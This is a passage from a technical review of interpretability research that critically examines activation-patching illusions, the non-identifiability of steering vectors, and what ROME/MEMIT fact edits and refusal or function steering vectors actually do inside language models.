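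Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. A random layer has learned nothing about names, so success there must come from the search and the surrounding network. Success is therefore likely whether or not the layer encodes name order, which makes it weak evidence that the layer does. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports a similar result for more flexible searches, which use non-linear maps between activations and the variables of a proposed algorithm. In randomly initialised models, which had not learned any algorithm, patches made with these maps produced the algorithm's predicted output over 80% of the time.

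The same mathematics applies to fact editing. A rank-one edit such as ROME replaces an MLP matrix W with W + abᵀ, which adds (b·x)a to the layer's output for an activation x. An intervention that subtracts (v·x)v from the activation adds −(v·x)Wv to the output. The two have the same effect if Wv points along a and −v·x rises and falls with b·x. The disconnected part of v, which W maps to zero, makes this easier because adjusting it can bring −v·x closer to b·x without changing Wv.

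Makelov and colleagues could closely approximate ROME edits this way in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL. When they removed the disconnected part of v, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. A rank-one edit can therefore work by activating a dormant pathway through a layer that had no role in recalling the fact, which would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts at layers where tracing found little. Makelov and colleagues don't consider this a defect of the edit, since editing is supposed to change the model, but the edit's success doesn't show that the layer had stored the fact.

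### The reply, and what remains of the dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that removing the disconnected part of a direction is a bad test, because good directions can fail it too. They apply the test to the third value in the tiny network, which does carry the signal. Its direction is (0, 0, 1), and its disconnected part, which the output weights (0, 2, 1) cancel out, is (0, −0.4, 0.8). Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, a loss of 80% of the effect.

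This result depends on the length of the remainder, which is about 0.45, whereas a patch along a direction uses a vector of length 1. Rescaling the remainder to length 1 gives (0, 0.894, 0.447), which produces hidden values of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 2×1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so nothing is lost. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the loss larger. But the misleading direction leaves a remainder that points the same way, so it also passes the rescaled test. The test can't distinguish the two directions because the tiny network has a single output, and the network doesn't settle the argument for either side. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the network's labels artificial, since rotating the hidden values makes the two directions swap roles. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP has 768 outputs, and the learned directions do give different results there.

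Wu and colleagues also doubt that the MLP result was a success. Patching along the MLP direction changed the predicted name only 4.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the residual-stream direction. They point out that a preference can halve without changing any answer, for example if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a single component rarely determines an answer, and that three components with effects of this size would be enough to change it. Even so, a researcher who required the answer to change would have rejected the MLP direction without knowing about dormant routes.

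In the experiments on facts, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may show only that something can force one particular answer, and that directions should have to work on new examples. This objection doesn't apply to the experiment on names, which used new names, objects, places and sentence templates for testing. The two sides have since moved closer. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote Wu and colleagues' reply, also co-wrote the conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). That version, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, adds that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset.

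Wu and colleagues still disagree with Makelov and colleagues about what the misleading directions are. Wu and colleagues see them as real facts about how a network distributes information. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP could contain two sets of directions that both carry name order and cancel each other out, and that the patch could change only one set. They consider this unlikely, because nearly every MLP between two communicating components would need such a pair. The random weights are a better reason for doubt, since a layer with random weights can't have learned to cancel anything.

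*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) offers a way to measure how much of an effect comes from the search. Copying the whole activation involves no training, so it shows what the network itself passes on at that point. Suppose changing the prompt moves the activation by Δ = (1, 0), while the output depends only on movement along w = (0, 1). Copying the whole activation then has an effect of w·Δ = 0, but copying only the part along d = (0.707, 0.707), halfway between Δ and w, has an effect of (w·d)(d·Δ) = 0.5. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

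Training DAS to make the desired answer as likely as possible produced such excesses at most of the sites examined inside the network. Changing only the training objective, so that it aimed for the effect the network produces by itself, removed most of the excess. This also casts a little doubt on the more credible direction in GPT-2. Its effect of 140.7% exceeds the 123.6% for the whole residual stream, and some of the difference may come from the training.

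A patch can mislead even without a disconnected direction. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that a search can also link two directions that the model uses for unrelated purposes. In one experiment, they trained a patch that made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the model preferred a singular or plural verb. The patch had a strong effect, although English has no such rule and a competent model shouldn't either.

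Another of their experiments tests the more plausible idea that Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers by computing whether to carry a one. If so, copying the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Sutter and colleagues found a direction, within a two-dimensional subspace, that let them control the tens digit this way. They then removed the subspace from the model's activations. If the model used it to add, accuracy should have fallen sharply, but it fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 99.12% on average. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that other components may have compensated for the loss, but the result still strongly suggests that the patch can control addition through a subspace the model barely needs for adding.

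### Why many vectors can have the same effect

Even when an intervention acts at the right layer, its success may not identify the right direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that infinitely many steering vectors have the same effect on a model's outputs. For a small push αv, the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens change roughly in proportion:

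scores(h + αv) ≈ scores(h) + αJv

The matrix J, called the Jacobian, records how quickly each token's score changes as each coordinate of the activation changes. Now suppose that v₀ is a vector the scores don't respond to, so that Jv₀ = 0. Mathematicians say that such a vector lies in the null space of J. Then:

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

Adding any multiple of v₀ to the steering vector therefore makes no difference to the scores, to a first approximation.

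In a model with three coordinates and two possible tokens, adding a steering vector v changes the token scores by Jv, where J has rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The vector v = (2, 0, 1) raises the scores by (3, 1). The vector v₀ = (1, 1, −1) changes neither score, so v − 5v₀ = (−3, −5, 6) also raises them by (3, 1). The vectors v and v − 5v₀ are at right angles, because their dot product is −6 + 0 + 6 = 0. If a developer says that v is the model's direction for politeness because adding it makes the model polite, she could say the same of v − 5v₀, which has no component along v.

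The algebra is correct, but it needs a vector v₀ with Jv₀ = 0, and a real model may not have one. A language model has many more tokens than coordinates, so every direction could have at least some effect on some token's score. Venkatesh and Kurapath reply that many directions probably have very little effect, which would make the vectors nearly, though not exactly, equivalent. J also changes from prompt to prompt, so a vector that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another. Only a vector in the null space for every prompt can be added safely to all of them. The approximation also holds only for small pushes, so it doesn't cover strong steering.

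### Do the experiments show it?

In their main test, Venkatesh and Kurapath steered Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B towards five traits, including formality and politeness. They compared the steering vector v with v plus a random vector at right angles to it, and used classifiers to score the trait in the outputs. With ten random vectors per trait, Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores) averaged 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen, both below the 0.2 cutoff under which they treat a difference as negligible.

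But a vector at right angles to v need not be in the null space of J. In the example above, (1, 0, −2) is at right angles to v, but adding it to v changes the effect on the token scores from (3, 1) to (2, −1). So the test did not use the kind of vector the derivation describes.

The added vectors may also have been too short to matter. They had a length of 1, and Venkatesh and Kurapath do not report the length of v. If v had a length of 20, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 would turn it by only about three degrees. The original and altered vectors would then work almost equally well even if the model were sensitive to every direction.

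Another of their tests avoids this problem by adding vectors as long as v and comparing the next-token scores directly. The added vectors shifted these scores by 54% to 105% as much as v had shifted them from the unsteered baseline, whereas vectors in the null space would have changed them very little. For truthfulness in Qwen, for example, v moved the scores by 113.06 and the added vector moved them by a further 118.24.

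Venkatesh and Kurapath instead emphasise that adding a perpendicular vector produced a shift only 0.47 to 0.73 times as large as replacing v with a random vector of the same length. But if a model responded equally to all directions, geometry alone would give a ratio of 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. If v has length L, adding a perpendicular vector of that length moves the activation by L, while replacing v with a random vector, which will be nearly perpendicular to v, moves it by about √2 × L. The ratios for Qwen were close to this prediction, between 0.67 and 0.73. Those for Llama were lower, between 0.47 and 0.68, so perpendicular directions may matter somewhat less in Llama, though they still matter.

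Venkatesh and Kurapath's estimate of the size of the null space has a similar problem. They recorded activations for 200 prompts, found that these varied appreciably in only 57 to 63 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions, and treated the rest as having no effect on behaviour. But changing the activations in a dimension can affect the output even if they barely varied in that dimension across the prompts. The dormant value in the tiny network never varied, yet it had twice as much influence on the output as the value that carried the signal. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify that the dimensions with little variation match the null space.

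It is also unclear whether v shifted the traits at all. Suppose a classifier rates the formality of a model's outputs at 0.50 without steering, 0.51 with v and 0.51 with another vector. The two vectors would then be equivalent only because neither does anything. If the scores were 0.50, 0.80 and 0.80, the equivalence would be interesting. Venkatesh and Kurapath say that steering reliably changes behaviour and plot trait scores for steering strengths from 0 to 3, but they report no effect size for v compared with no steering.

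Principal component analysis finds the direction in which activations vary most. For sentiment in Llama, the vector it produced pointed partly opposite to the difference-of-means vector (cosine similarity of −0.54), yet the difference between their effects was small (d = 0.19). Either both vectors changed the sentiment by about the same amount, or neither changed it much.

Not all the differences were small. When they tested vectors on three kinds of prompt, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on prompts like those used to build the vector. They attribute this to the classifiers' higher variance on these traits. But d is divided by the spread of the scores, so greater spread should make d smaller for a given difference.

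A direct test would start with a steering vector v that clearly changes a trait, calculate J on many prompts, and add a vector of the same length as v that J sends almost to zero on all of them. The derivation predicts that the effect would survive this addition but not the addition of an equally long vector that J does not send close to zero. It could well be true that outputs alone may not single out a direction, but these experiments add little to the algebra. Activations can also provide evidence. In the numerical example, the developer could check whether polite and impolite prompts produce activations that differ along (2, 0, 1) or along (−3, −5, 6).

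### What would make success informative

An intervention is better evidence for an explanation if it would probably have failed had the explanation been false. Matched controls help to establish this, provided there are enough of them. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steers the kind of event a model writes about, and it found that a random direction lowered the share of "social" events by 6.58 percentage points at one strength and 7.81 at another. At the first strength, the intended direction raised the share by 23.70 points relative to the random direction with one sign and lowered it by 17.78 with the other. However, the study used only one random direction.

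*They Infer What You Meant* (2026) tests a vector for what a user wants from a reply against 48 random directions, none of which separated the two kinds of reply as well. This gives a p-value of 1/49 ≈ 0.02, the smallest possible with 48 controls. The paper also tests the rival explanation that the vector only changes how the reply opens. Leaving out the first sentence did not change the measured effect in Qwen-7B, and steering with a vector for the opening did not reproduce the effect.

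When a search has optimised the intervention, the controls should be optimised the same way. In Wang and Veitch's work, random heads looked useless until the edits to them were optimised too. Researchers can also run the same search at a site that should have no role, or in a layer with random weights. If it succeeds there too, success at the favoured site provides little evidence about what the model has learned.

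An explanation gains more support when it correctly predicts where an intervention will fail, especially if a rival explanation predicts success. Billa predicts when steering will fail. If even a non-linear classifier can't read a concept from the activations, every steering method should fail. If a non-linear classifier can read it but the model's own readout can't, difference-of-means steering should fail, while a non-linear method might succeed. A developer could test the second prediction by trying both methods on the same concept.

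*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) tests whether a "correct answer" vector in Gemma 3 4B represents correctness. If it does, the vector should favour correct answers regardless of how probable they were beforehand. The alternative explanation is that its effect depends on which answer is already more probable. Both explanations predict success when the correct answer starts out more probable, so success on those questions can't distinguish them. When the incorrect answer started out more probable, the vector favoured it on both datasets, as the alternative explanation predicts.

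Agreement between methods is useful if the methods could have disagreed. Makelov and colleagues found their residual-stream direction by training it on the model's outputs. They then used the attention heads that copy the name to calculate which direction would most strongly shift attention from one name to the other. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.78, whereas random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.03. They also found that the earlier heads write along the learned direction. A misleading direction would have been unlikely to pass both checks. By contrast, the accurate probes and effective steering vectors in the original truthfulness recipe came from the same activations, so their agreement was partly guaranteed.

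Researchers can also measure how reliable their tests are. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) establishes which interventions reach the right answer by the wrong mechanism, then scores detection methods against those results. A developer who knows how often a check catches such cases can use that rate to estimate the denominator in Bayes' rule instead of guessing it.

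## What working edits and steering vectors do inside the model

People usually describe ROME and MEMIT as overwriting a stored fact, and a steering vector as turning a concept up or down. Both are claims about what happens inside the model, so researchers can check them. Several groups did so in 2025 and 2026, and neither description has held up completely.

### What overwriting would look like

*KnowledgeDebugger* includes an example in which an edited answer passes through the model differently from the original one, which shouldn't happen if ROME or MEMIT simply replaced a fact. A ROME edit at layer 17 changed Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany. In the unedited model, nothing related to South Africa appears among the logit lens's top ten tokens until layer 39, where "Cape" (probably the start of "Cape Town") enters the list. After the edit, "Germany" is the top token by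 layer 24.

*One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar exaggeration across 1,000 facts. In GPT-2 XL, the layer that ROME edits normally added 0.13 to the answer's score. After an edit, it added 4.55 to the new answer's score, 35 times as much. The model gave the true answers an average probability of 0.045 before the edits and gave their false replacements 0.87 afterward. The effect was much weaker in LLaMA-3.2, where the average probability rose only from about 0.00002 to 0.0002.

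An edit might need such a strong signal because it has to outweigh the contributions of the layers it leaves unchanged. Suppose that an activation has only two coordinates, the scores for "Paris" and "Rome". For the Eiffel Tower, one layer adds (1, 0) and the other layers together add (2, 0), so the total is (3, 0) and the model outputs "Paris". If an edit makes the first layer add (0, 1) instead, the total is (2, 1) and the model still outputs "Paris". If the edited layer adds (0, 4), the total is (2, 4) and the model outputs "Rome", although the other layers still add (2, 0).

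### One mask that undoes many edits

Holmov and colleagues believe that ROME and MEMIT edits work only by outweighing, and that they do so in the same way for every fact. To test this, they trained a mask of ones and zeros, with one entry for each weight in the edited matrix. The mask keeps the weights marked 1 and sets the others to zero. They trained it to make the model prefer the old answer again, while removing few weights and keeping the model's predictions close to those of the unedited model.

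For ROME, a single mask was trained on 3,000 separate edits and tested on 1,700 edits to other facts. If each edit changed the layer in its own way, a mask trained on some facts should not undo edits to others. For MEMIT, which edits several neighbouring layers, 1,000 facts were inserted at once, and the mask was trained on just one of those layers and tested on 1,000 different edits.

| Method and model | Weights removed from the layer | Training edits reversed | New edits reversed | New edits with the original top answer |
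|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 83% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, LLaMA-3.2 | 10.0% | 90% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 | 15.3% | 87% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 82% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, LLaMA-3.2 | 8.8% | 87% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 | 7.9% | 88% | 70% | 60% |

An edit counts as reversed if the masked model assigns a higher probability to the old answer than to the new one. Without the mask, the old answer was more probable for at most 7.2% of edits. The last column shows how often the masked model's top prediction matched that of the unedited model.

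The mask also repaired some of the general damage that ROME causes. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. In GPT-2 XL, ROME raised it from 17.8 to 44.5 on average, and the mask brought it down to 25.7. The worst edit raised perplexity to about 22 million, and the same mask reduced it to 55.

In another experiment, Holmov and colleagues kept the mask active while ROME made its edits, and the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that edits depend on a shared set of weights. In their account, the edited layer writes an exaggerated signal, later attention layers attend to it too strongly, and the old fact is still in the model but can't reach the output.

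### Reading the mask result

The results for new facts are good evidence that information about the old answers survives somewhere in the edited model. Those answers were not in the mask's training data, so it could not have memorised them. But it might have learned which answers tend to be true, because the training and test facts covered the same ten relations, such as native language. Holmov and colleagues therefore tested it on ten other relations, where it reversed 77% of ROME edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in LLaMA-3.2.

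The figure for LLaMA-3.2 is not far above 50%, which a model with no preference would score. But even a perfect reversal might not reach 100%, since models don't know every fact in these datasets. In *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), which used similar facts, the unedited GPT-J preferred the true answer for only 79% of them.

A fact can survive elsewhere in the model after an edit overwrites it in one layer. In the two-coordinate example, suppose the layer's matrix starts as the identity matrix and the tower's key is (1, 0). The edit changes the matrix's rows to (0, 0) and (4, 1). A mask that removes the 4 leaves the rows (0, 0) and (0, 1), so the layer now maps the tower's key to (0, 0). The total is now (2, 0) and the model outputs "Paris" again, even though the layer's old contribution of (1, 0) has not come back. Reversal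 can therefore succeed even when the edit overwrote the fact in one layer, as long as other layers can supply it.

It is less clear that the mask reveals how the edits worked. Only 18% of the weights it removed were among those that ROME had changed most. In GPT-2 XL, the average change at the removed positions was about a tenth of the average over the whole matrix. The mask therefore deletes many weights that the edit barely touched. It is a second intervention that counteracts the edit, and it can do so without showing how the edit produced its effect. Training an intervention to produce a result can also make it succeed at places with no special role, as Wang and Veitch found with attention heads.

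Holmov and colleagues also tried the simpler, more direct method of setting to zero the 30% of weights that ROME had changed most, which reversed over 90% of edits. This is less surprising, because deleting most of an edit should remove most of its effect. The trained mask needed to remove only a third as many weights, and these were concentrated in a few output coordinates, one of which lost 74.6% of its weights. The edits do seem to have something in common, but it may be that the same damage disrupts many of them, not that they work the same way.

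The blocking experiment has a similar problem. ROME's formula is designed for a matrix in which every weight can change. If the mask also applies to the new weights, it deletes part of each update, as it would delete the 4 in the example. The edit would then fail whether or not another route was available. A fairer test would calculate the best update using only the remaining weights, and would compare the trained mask with random masks of the same size. Even in the original experiment, 38% of edits succeeded with the mask in place, so the shared weights are not strictly necessary.

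### Too much attention or a stronger signal

Holmov and colleagues infer excess attention from how much each attention layer adds to the score of the new answer. These contributions rose sharply after editing and fell again with the mask, while the later MLP layers behaved much as before. However, a head's contribution depends on both how strongly it attends to a position and what signal it copies from there. Suppose a head gives the subject's last token an attention weight of 0.2 and copies from it a signal worth 1 point for "Rome", adding 0.2 to the score. If an edit makes the signal 35 times stronger, the head adds 7 even though its attention weight hasn't changed.

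Wang and colleagues had measured the attention weights directly while investigating why editing one fact makes a model get others wrong. After a ROME edit moved the Eiffel Tower to New York, GPT-J might say that the tower's colour was New York. On questions about other properties of the edited subject, the model preferred the true answer in 79.7% of cases before editing and 11.9% after. On ordinary questions about neighbouring subjects, the share fell only from 82.4% to 79.5%, but it fell from 62.0% to 30.4% when the prompt mentioned the edited fact first.

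The errors were worse when the edit caused a larger increase in the final token's attention to the edited subject. The correlation between the probability of the wrong answer and the largest increase in any attention head was 0.53 on one kind of question and 0.55 on the other. When Wang and colleagues replaced the edited model's attention weights in ten consecutive layers with those of the unedited model, the probability of the wrong answer fell by 54% on one kind of question and 90% on the other. Excess attention therefore causes at least some of the side effects.

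Their results count against Holmov and colleagues' claim that the shift in attention also makes the edit succeed. Wang and colleagues found the heads whose attention had shifted most and added a penalty during editing that kept them close to their original behaviour. Across five models and five editing methods, the penalty greatly reduced the side effects, but edit success fell by only 0.19%. If edits worked by capturing attention, restraining the worst-affected heads should have lowered the success rate more. However, the penalty did not constrain the other heads, and a smaller rise in attention might be enough for an edit to succeed. A more direct test would be to restore the original attention weights in an edited model on the prompt that the edit targets, and see whether it still gives the new answer.

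*The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) confirms that attention matters, but this doesn't settle whether edits overwrite the old fact. The paper compares each layer's contribution before and after successful edits by finetuning, ROME, MEMIT and a method that puts the new fact in the prompt. In all of them, middle-to-late attention layers account for most of the shift towards the new answer, and attention and MLP layers in the middle of the model both reduce support for the old one. The prompt-based method changes no weights, so it can't have overwritten anything. But under Meng and colleagues' earlier proposal, attention carries a fact from the subject to the end of the prompt, so it would also deliver the new answer if an edit had overwritten the old fact. The reduced support from MLP layers fits poorly with the idea that only attention changes.

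### Old answers that return

Researchers can also test whether a fact survives an edit by changing the prompt, without touching the weights. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to a plain prompt but reverts to the original after some added context. They edited a model to complete "The President of the United States is" with "Donald Trump" instead of "Joe Biden". The edited model went back to "Joe Biden" when they put the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" before the prompt.

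Xie and colleagues tested edited models with three kinds of context: a question, a repetition of the old answer, and a Wikipedia summary about it. With the summary, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct returned to the old answer in 55% of cases after editing with ROME, 53% with MEMIT, and 73% with AlphaEdit, a newer method. Barez and colleagues credit AlphaEdit with largely reducing the side effects of earlier editors, so an edit can do less damage elsewhere and still be easier to undo. Xie and colleagues built the test from cases in which reversion had occurred, so these percentages are not general failure rates.

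They traced the reversion to two places. In early layers, the added context made the new answer harder to read from the subject's last token, but the old answer did not overtake it there. In later layers, certain attention heads carried information about the old answer to the end of the prompt, where it overtook the new one. This is consistent with the old fact remaining outside the edited layer.

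However, the contexts all contain or describe the old answer, so the heads could be copying "Joe Biden" from the prompt instead of recalling that Biden was president. Putting an unrelated politician's name in the same contexts would help distinguish these explanations. If the edited model then named that politician just as often, the reversion would be little evidence that it still knew the old answer.

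He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, avoided this problem by examining GPT-J's predictions after ROME edits without adding the old answer to the prompt. The old answer was still among the ten most probable tokens in 46% of cases. They suggest that ROME adds "a stronger competing signal" and leaves the original knowledge in place. The 46% figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, since "Paris" could rank in the top ten for a question about a European landmark just because it is a famous city. The evidence would be stronger if old answers appeared in the top ten more often than equally familiar wrong ones.

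Their results on two-step questions tell us more about what an edit does. Suppose an edit makes the Eiffel Tower the tallest building in the world. The model should now say that the world's tallest building is in France, but it may answer "Eiffel Tower", as if it had stopped after the first step. He and colleagues measured how often the answer to the first step blocked the correct final answer:

blocked share = (correct after removing the first-step answer − correct before) / correct after removing it

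Removing the first-step answer from the candidates raised the unedited model's correct answers from 121 to 125, so the first-step answer had been blocking 3.2% of those 125. After edits at layer 5, removing it raised correct answers from 85 to 121, a blocked share of 29.8%. With the same fact inserted at six layers, correct answers rose from 23 to 52, a blocked share of 55.8%. The extra copies apparently strengthen a signal that was already too strong.

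Judging by these numbers, some edits also seem less superficial than they look. In 36 cases, the model edited at layer 5 ranked the correct final answer behind the intrusive one, so later layers had apparently used the new fact to take the next step. Editing the first fact in a two-step question gave 28.3% accuracy at layer 5 but 3.3% at layer 20, while editing the second fact gave 3.9% and 10.0%, probably because the model needs the first fact before it can look up the second. Late edits also generalised badly to rewordings, which accounts for part of the fall from 28.3% to 3.3%. Hase and colleagues had found that the choice of layer hardly affected whether the model gave the new answer, but it clearly affects whether the model can use that answer in a further step.

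He and colleagues explain the poor generalisation by comparing the keys that ROME relies on. The average similarity between a subject's key in the original prompt and its key in a reworded prompt fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25. If the key changes, the edited matrix returns less of the new value. Added context could weaken an edit in the same way, which may be why the new answer was harder to read in the early layers in Xie and colleagues' experiments.

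### Where the effect of a steering vector travels

If a steering vector turns a concept up, later layers should respond to the added vector as they would to a naturally stronger version of the concept. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced refusal vectors through three models with two to eight billion parameters. They treated each model as a network of connections between components and compared steered and unsteered runs on the same prompts to estimate how much each connection contributed to the change in the response.

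About 10% of the connections after the steered layer were enough to recover 85% of steering's effect on the model's choice of tokens. The researchers measured this by steering the model while resetting the remaining connections to their unsteered values. Random sets of connections twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect.

Cheng and colleagues also compared the difference-of-means vector with two kinds of trained vector. The vectors pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42, but roughly 90% of the connections they used were the same, and the connections found for one vector also worked for the others. This helps explain how dissimilar vectors can have similar effects. It is less clear whether the shared connections are specific to refusal, because the researchers steered at the same layer each time and did not trace a vector for an unrelated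 behaviour. Their method also follows the added vector to the output, and the model may decide to refuse by a different route when it is not steered.

The most informative experiment separates where an attention head looks from what it copies. Cheng and colleagues steered with the difference-of-means vector while holding one part of the computation at its unsteered value:

- Freezing where every head looked reduced the steering effect by 8.83% on average.
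- Freezing what the heads copied reduced it by 64%.
- Removing only the vector's direct contribution to what they copied reduced it by 47%.
- Removing its direct contribution to the input of the MLP layers reduced it by 45.17%.

Attention heads mostly attend to the same positions as they would without the steering vector, and pick up the vector there. The evidence on edited models doesn't show whether edits also work this way or instead work by attracting attention. Freezing attention in the edited models would be a good way to test this.

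The same analysis also made some seemingly meaningless vectors partly interpretable. When Cheng and colleagues applied Gemma 2's final readout to one of the learned vectors, they got unrelated fragments of text. After they passed the vector through the matrix that determines what a single attention head copies, the top tokens included "prohibition" and "forbidding". They chose which of the top 20 tokens to display, so some of the clarity comes from selection. They also found a head that removed harm-related content while the rest of the model added it, which shows that a single vector can push different components in opposite directions.

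When the researchers used their tracing results to choose which of the vector's coordinates to keep, they could set 85% of them to zero in Gemma 2, 88% in Qwen 3 and 96% in Llama 3.2 and still keep most of its effect. But keeping the largest coordinates also worked until they had removed about 80%, and removing 40% at random did little harm. The effect is therefore spread redundantly over many coordinates, and tracing is most useful for removing more than about 80% of them. These findings concern one behaviour, and one layer in each model.

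### A changed state or a push towards an answer

Knowing which components carry a vector doesn't tell us how the model uses it. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) distinguishes between changing a value that the model goes on to use and making a particular answer more likely. Suppose a model has reached 3 in a calculation and someone changes its internal value to 7. If the model uses the new value, it should answer 9 when the next instruction is "add 2" and 14 when it is "double it". An intervention that only makes the answer 9 more likely would do so under either instruction.

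Shih and colleagues first showed that a true change of state is possible. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. The state included a hidden bit that depended on the order of the moves. They then flipped this bit in the model's activations without changing the written text. The model applied the next move to the altered state in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random changes of the same kind. When they changed the next move, the result changed accordingly.

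They then tried a function vector, a steering vector built by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads while a model performs a task. On the first version of the task, it produced the intended next state in 64.3% of cases, not far below the 80% for the direct change. But at most 13.4% of the vector's squared length lay in the part of the activation that the direct change had used. The two interventions therefore had similar effects on the next answer while acting on the activation in very different ways.

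The researchers tested whether function vectors recreate a natural state in more ordinary tasks, using verb tenses in Qwen2.5-7B and English-to-Spanish translation in Llama 3.1 8B. They gave each model examples with the answers shuffled, so that the task was unclear, and steered it towards the correct answer. For comparison, they copied in the final token's activations from a prompt with correct examples, at the steered layer and every later one. The table shows each effect as a fraction of the effect of copying.

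| Change at one layer | Qwen, verb tenses | Llama, translation |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector at its usual strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| The same vector scaled to the natural difference between prompts | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Activation copied from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Natural difference scaled up to the function vector's length | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Function vector for a different task, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
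| Random direction, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. At a natural size they had almost no effect, and the model's own activation from the correct prompt had almost no effect either. The steering therefore did not work by recreating the state that the model reaches at that layer and token when it understands the task.

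The direction also mattered more in Llama, where only the intended vector had a clear positive effect. In Qwen, a vector for the wrong task worked slightly better than the right one, so a developer who compared the intended vector only with a random direction would have overestimated its specificity. Shih and colleagues used a different task, layer and strength for each model, so this isn't necessarily a general difference between Qwen and Llama.

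The researchers tested whether the model converts the oversized vector into a proper task state a few layers later. They added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it again at a later one. If the model had already converted it, the effect should have survived the subtraction. In all fourteen cases they examined, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network, by which point unrelated directions were also affecting the answer.

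They also tested whether the vector represents the correct answer regardless of its label. The prompt assigned the correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels, and they then swapped the labels. Without steering, Qwen followed the assignment in 93.3% of cases and Llama in 70.3%. Part of the steering effect stayed with the same label whatever it meant, and the part that depended on the label's meaning slightly favoured the wrong answer in both models.

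These experiments don't rule out a natural task state elsewhere. The researchers steered at an early layer, where the model may not yet have worked out the task, and changed only the final token. A task state might develop later or be spread over the examples in the prompt. The small natural difference at that layer also partly explains why the ratios of 77 and 26 are so large.

### A "correct answer" vector that favours wrong answers

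A vector can be misnamed even if its effect is consistent. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* proposes that vectors for correctness, safety or lack of bias often reflect how probable the model already finds an answer. An answer's "basin" is the set of all responses that give that answer, and the basin's mass is their total probability. If ten differently worded solutions all end in 42, their probabilities add up to the mass of 42.

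The researchers built their "correct answer" vector for Gemma 3 4B as a difference of means, using examples from SafetyBench and from BBQ, a test of social bias. In every example, the model already assigned the correct answer a higher probability, so correctness coincided with probability, much as the concept coincided with the topic in the skewed examples that Xenos and colleagues planted.

On new questions, the answer that was more probable before steering gained proportionally more from it, even when that answer was wrong. A vector that only made the model more decisive would have this effect. Suppose steering multiplies the log odds between two answers by 1.5. If the correct answer starts at 70%, its odds rise from about 2.33 to 3.56, and its probability rises to 78%. If it starts at 30%, its probability falls to 22%. On questions that the model mostly gets right, average accuracy might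 improve, and a developer could easily mistake the vector for a direction for correctness.

Further evidence came from probes trained only on pairs of wrong answers, to pick the one that the model rated more probable. In Qwen2.5-7B, these probes still chose the correct answer to 78% of four-choice science questions, compared with 50% for ranking the answers by the average log-probability of their text. A probe that tracks the model's preferences can therefore look like a truth detector, because those preferences are usually right.

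One result suggests that the probes track more than the probability the model gives each answer. On school mathematics problems, the researchers trained one probe on examples where the model rated the correct answer most likely and another on examples where it rated the correct answer least likely. If the probes had tracked only probability, the second should have tended to choose unlikely answers and done badly. It still chose a correct solution for 70.7% of problems, compared with 78.7% for the first. The steering evidence is also limited because it comes from a single model and shows which answer gained more, not how often the model's final choice changed.

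### Why the same vector works on some prompts only

The answer-basin account attributes some differences between prompts to what the model already prefers. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a geometric explanation. A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions must overlap, and a vector for one concept will also affect others. Whether these side effects help or hinder steering depends on the mixture of concepts in the prompt.

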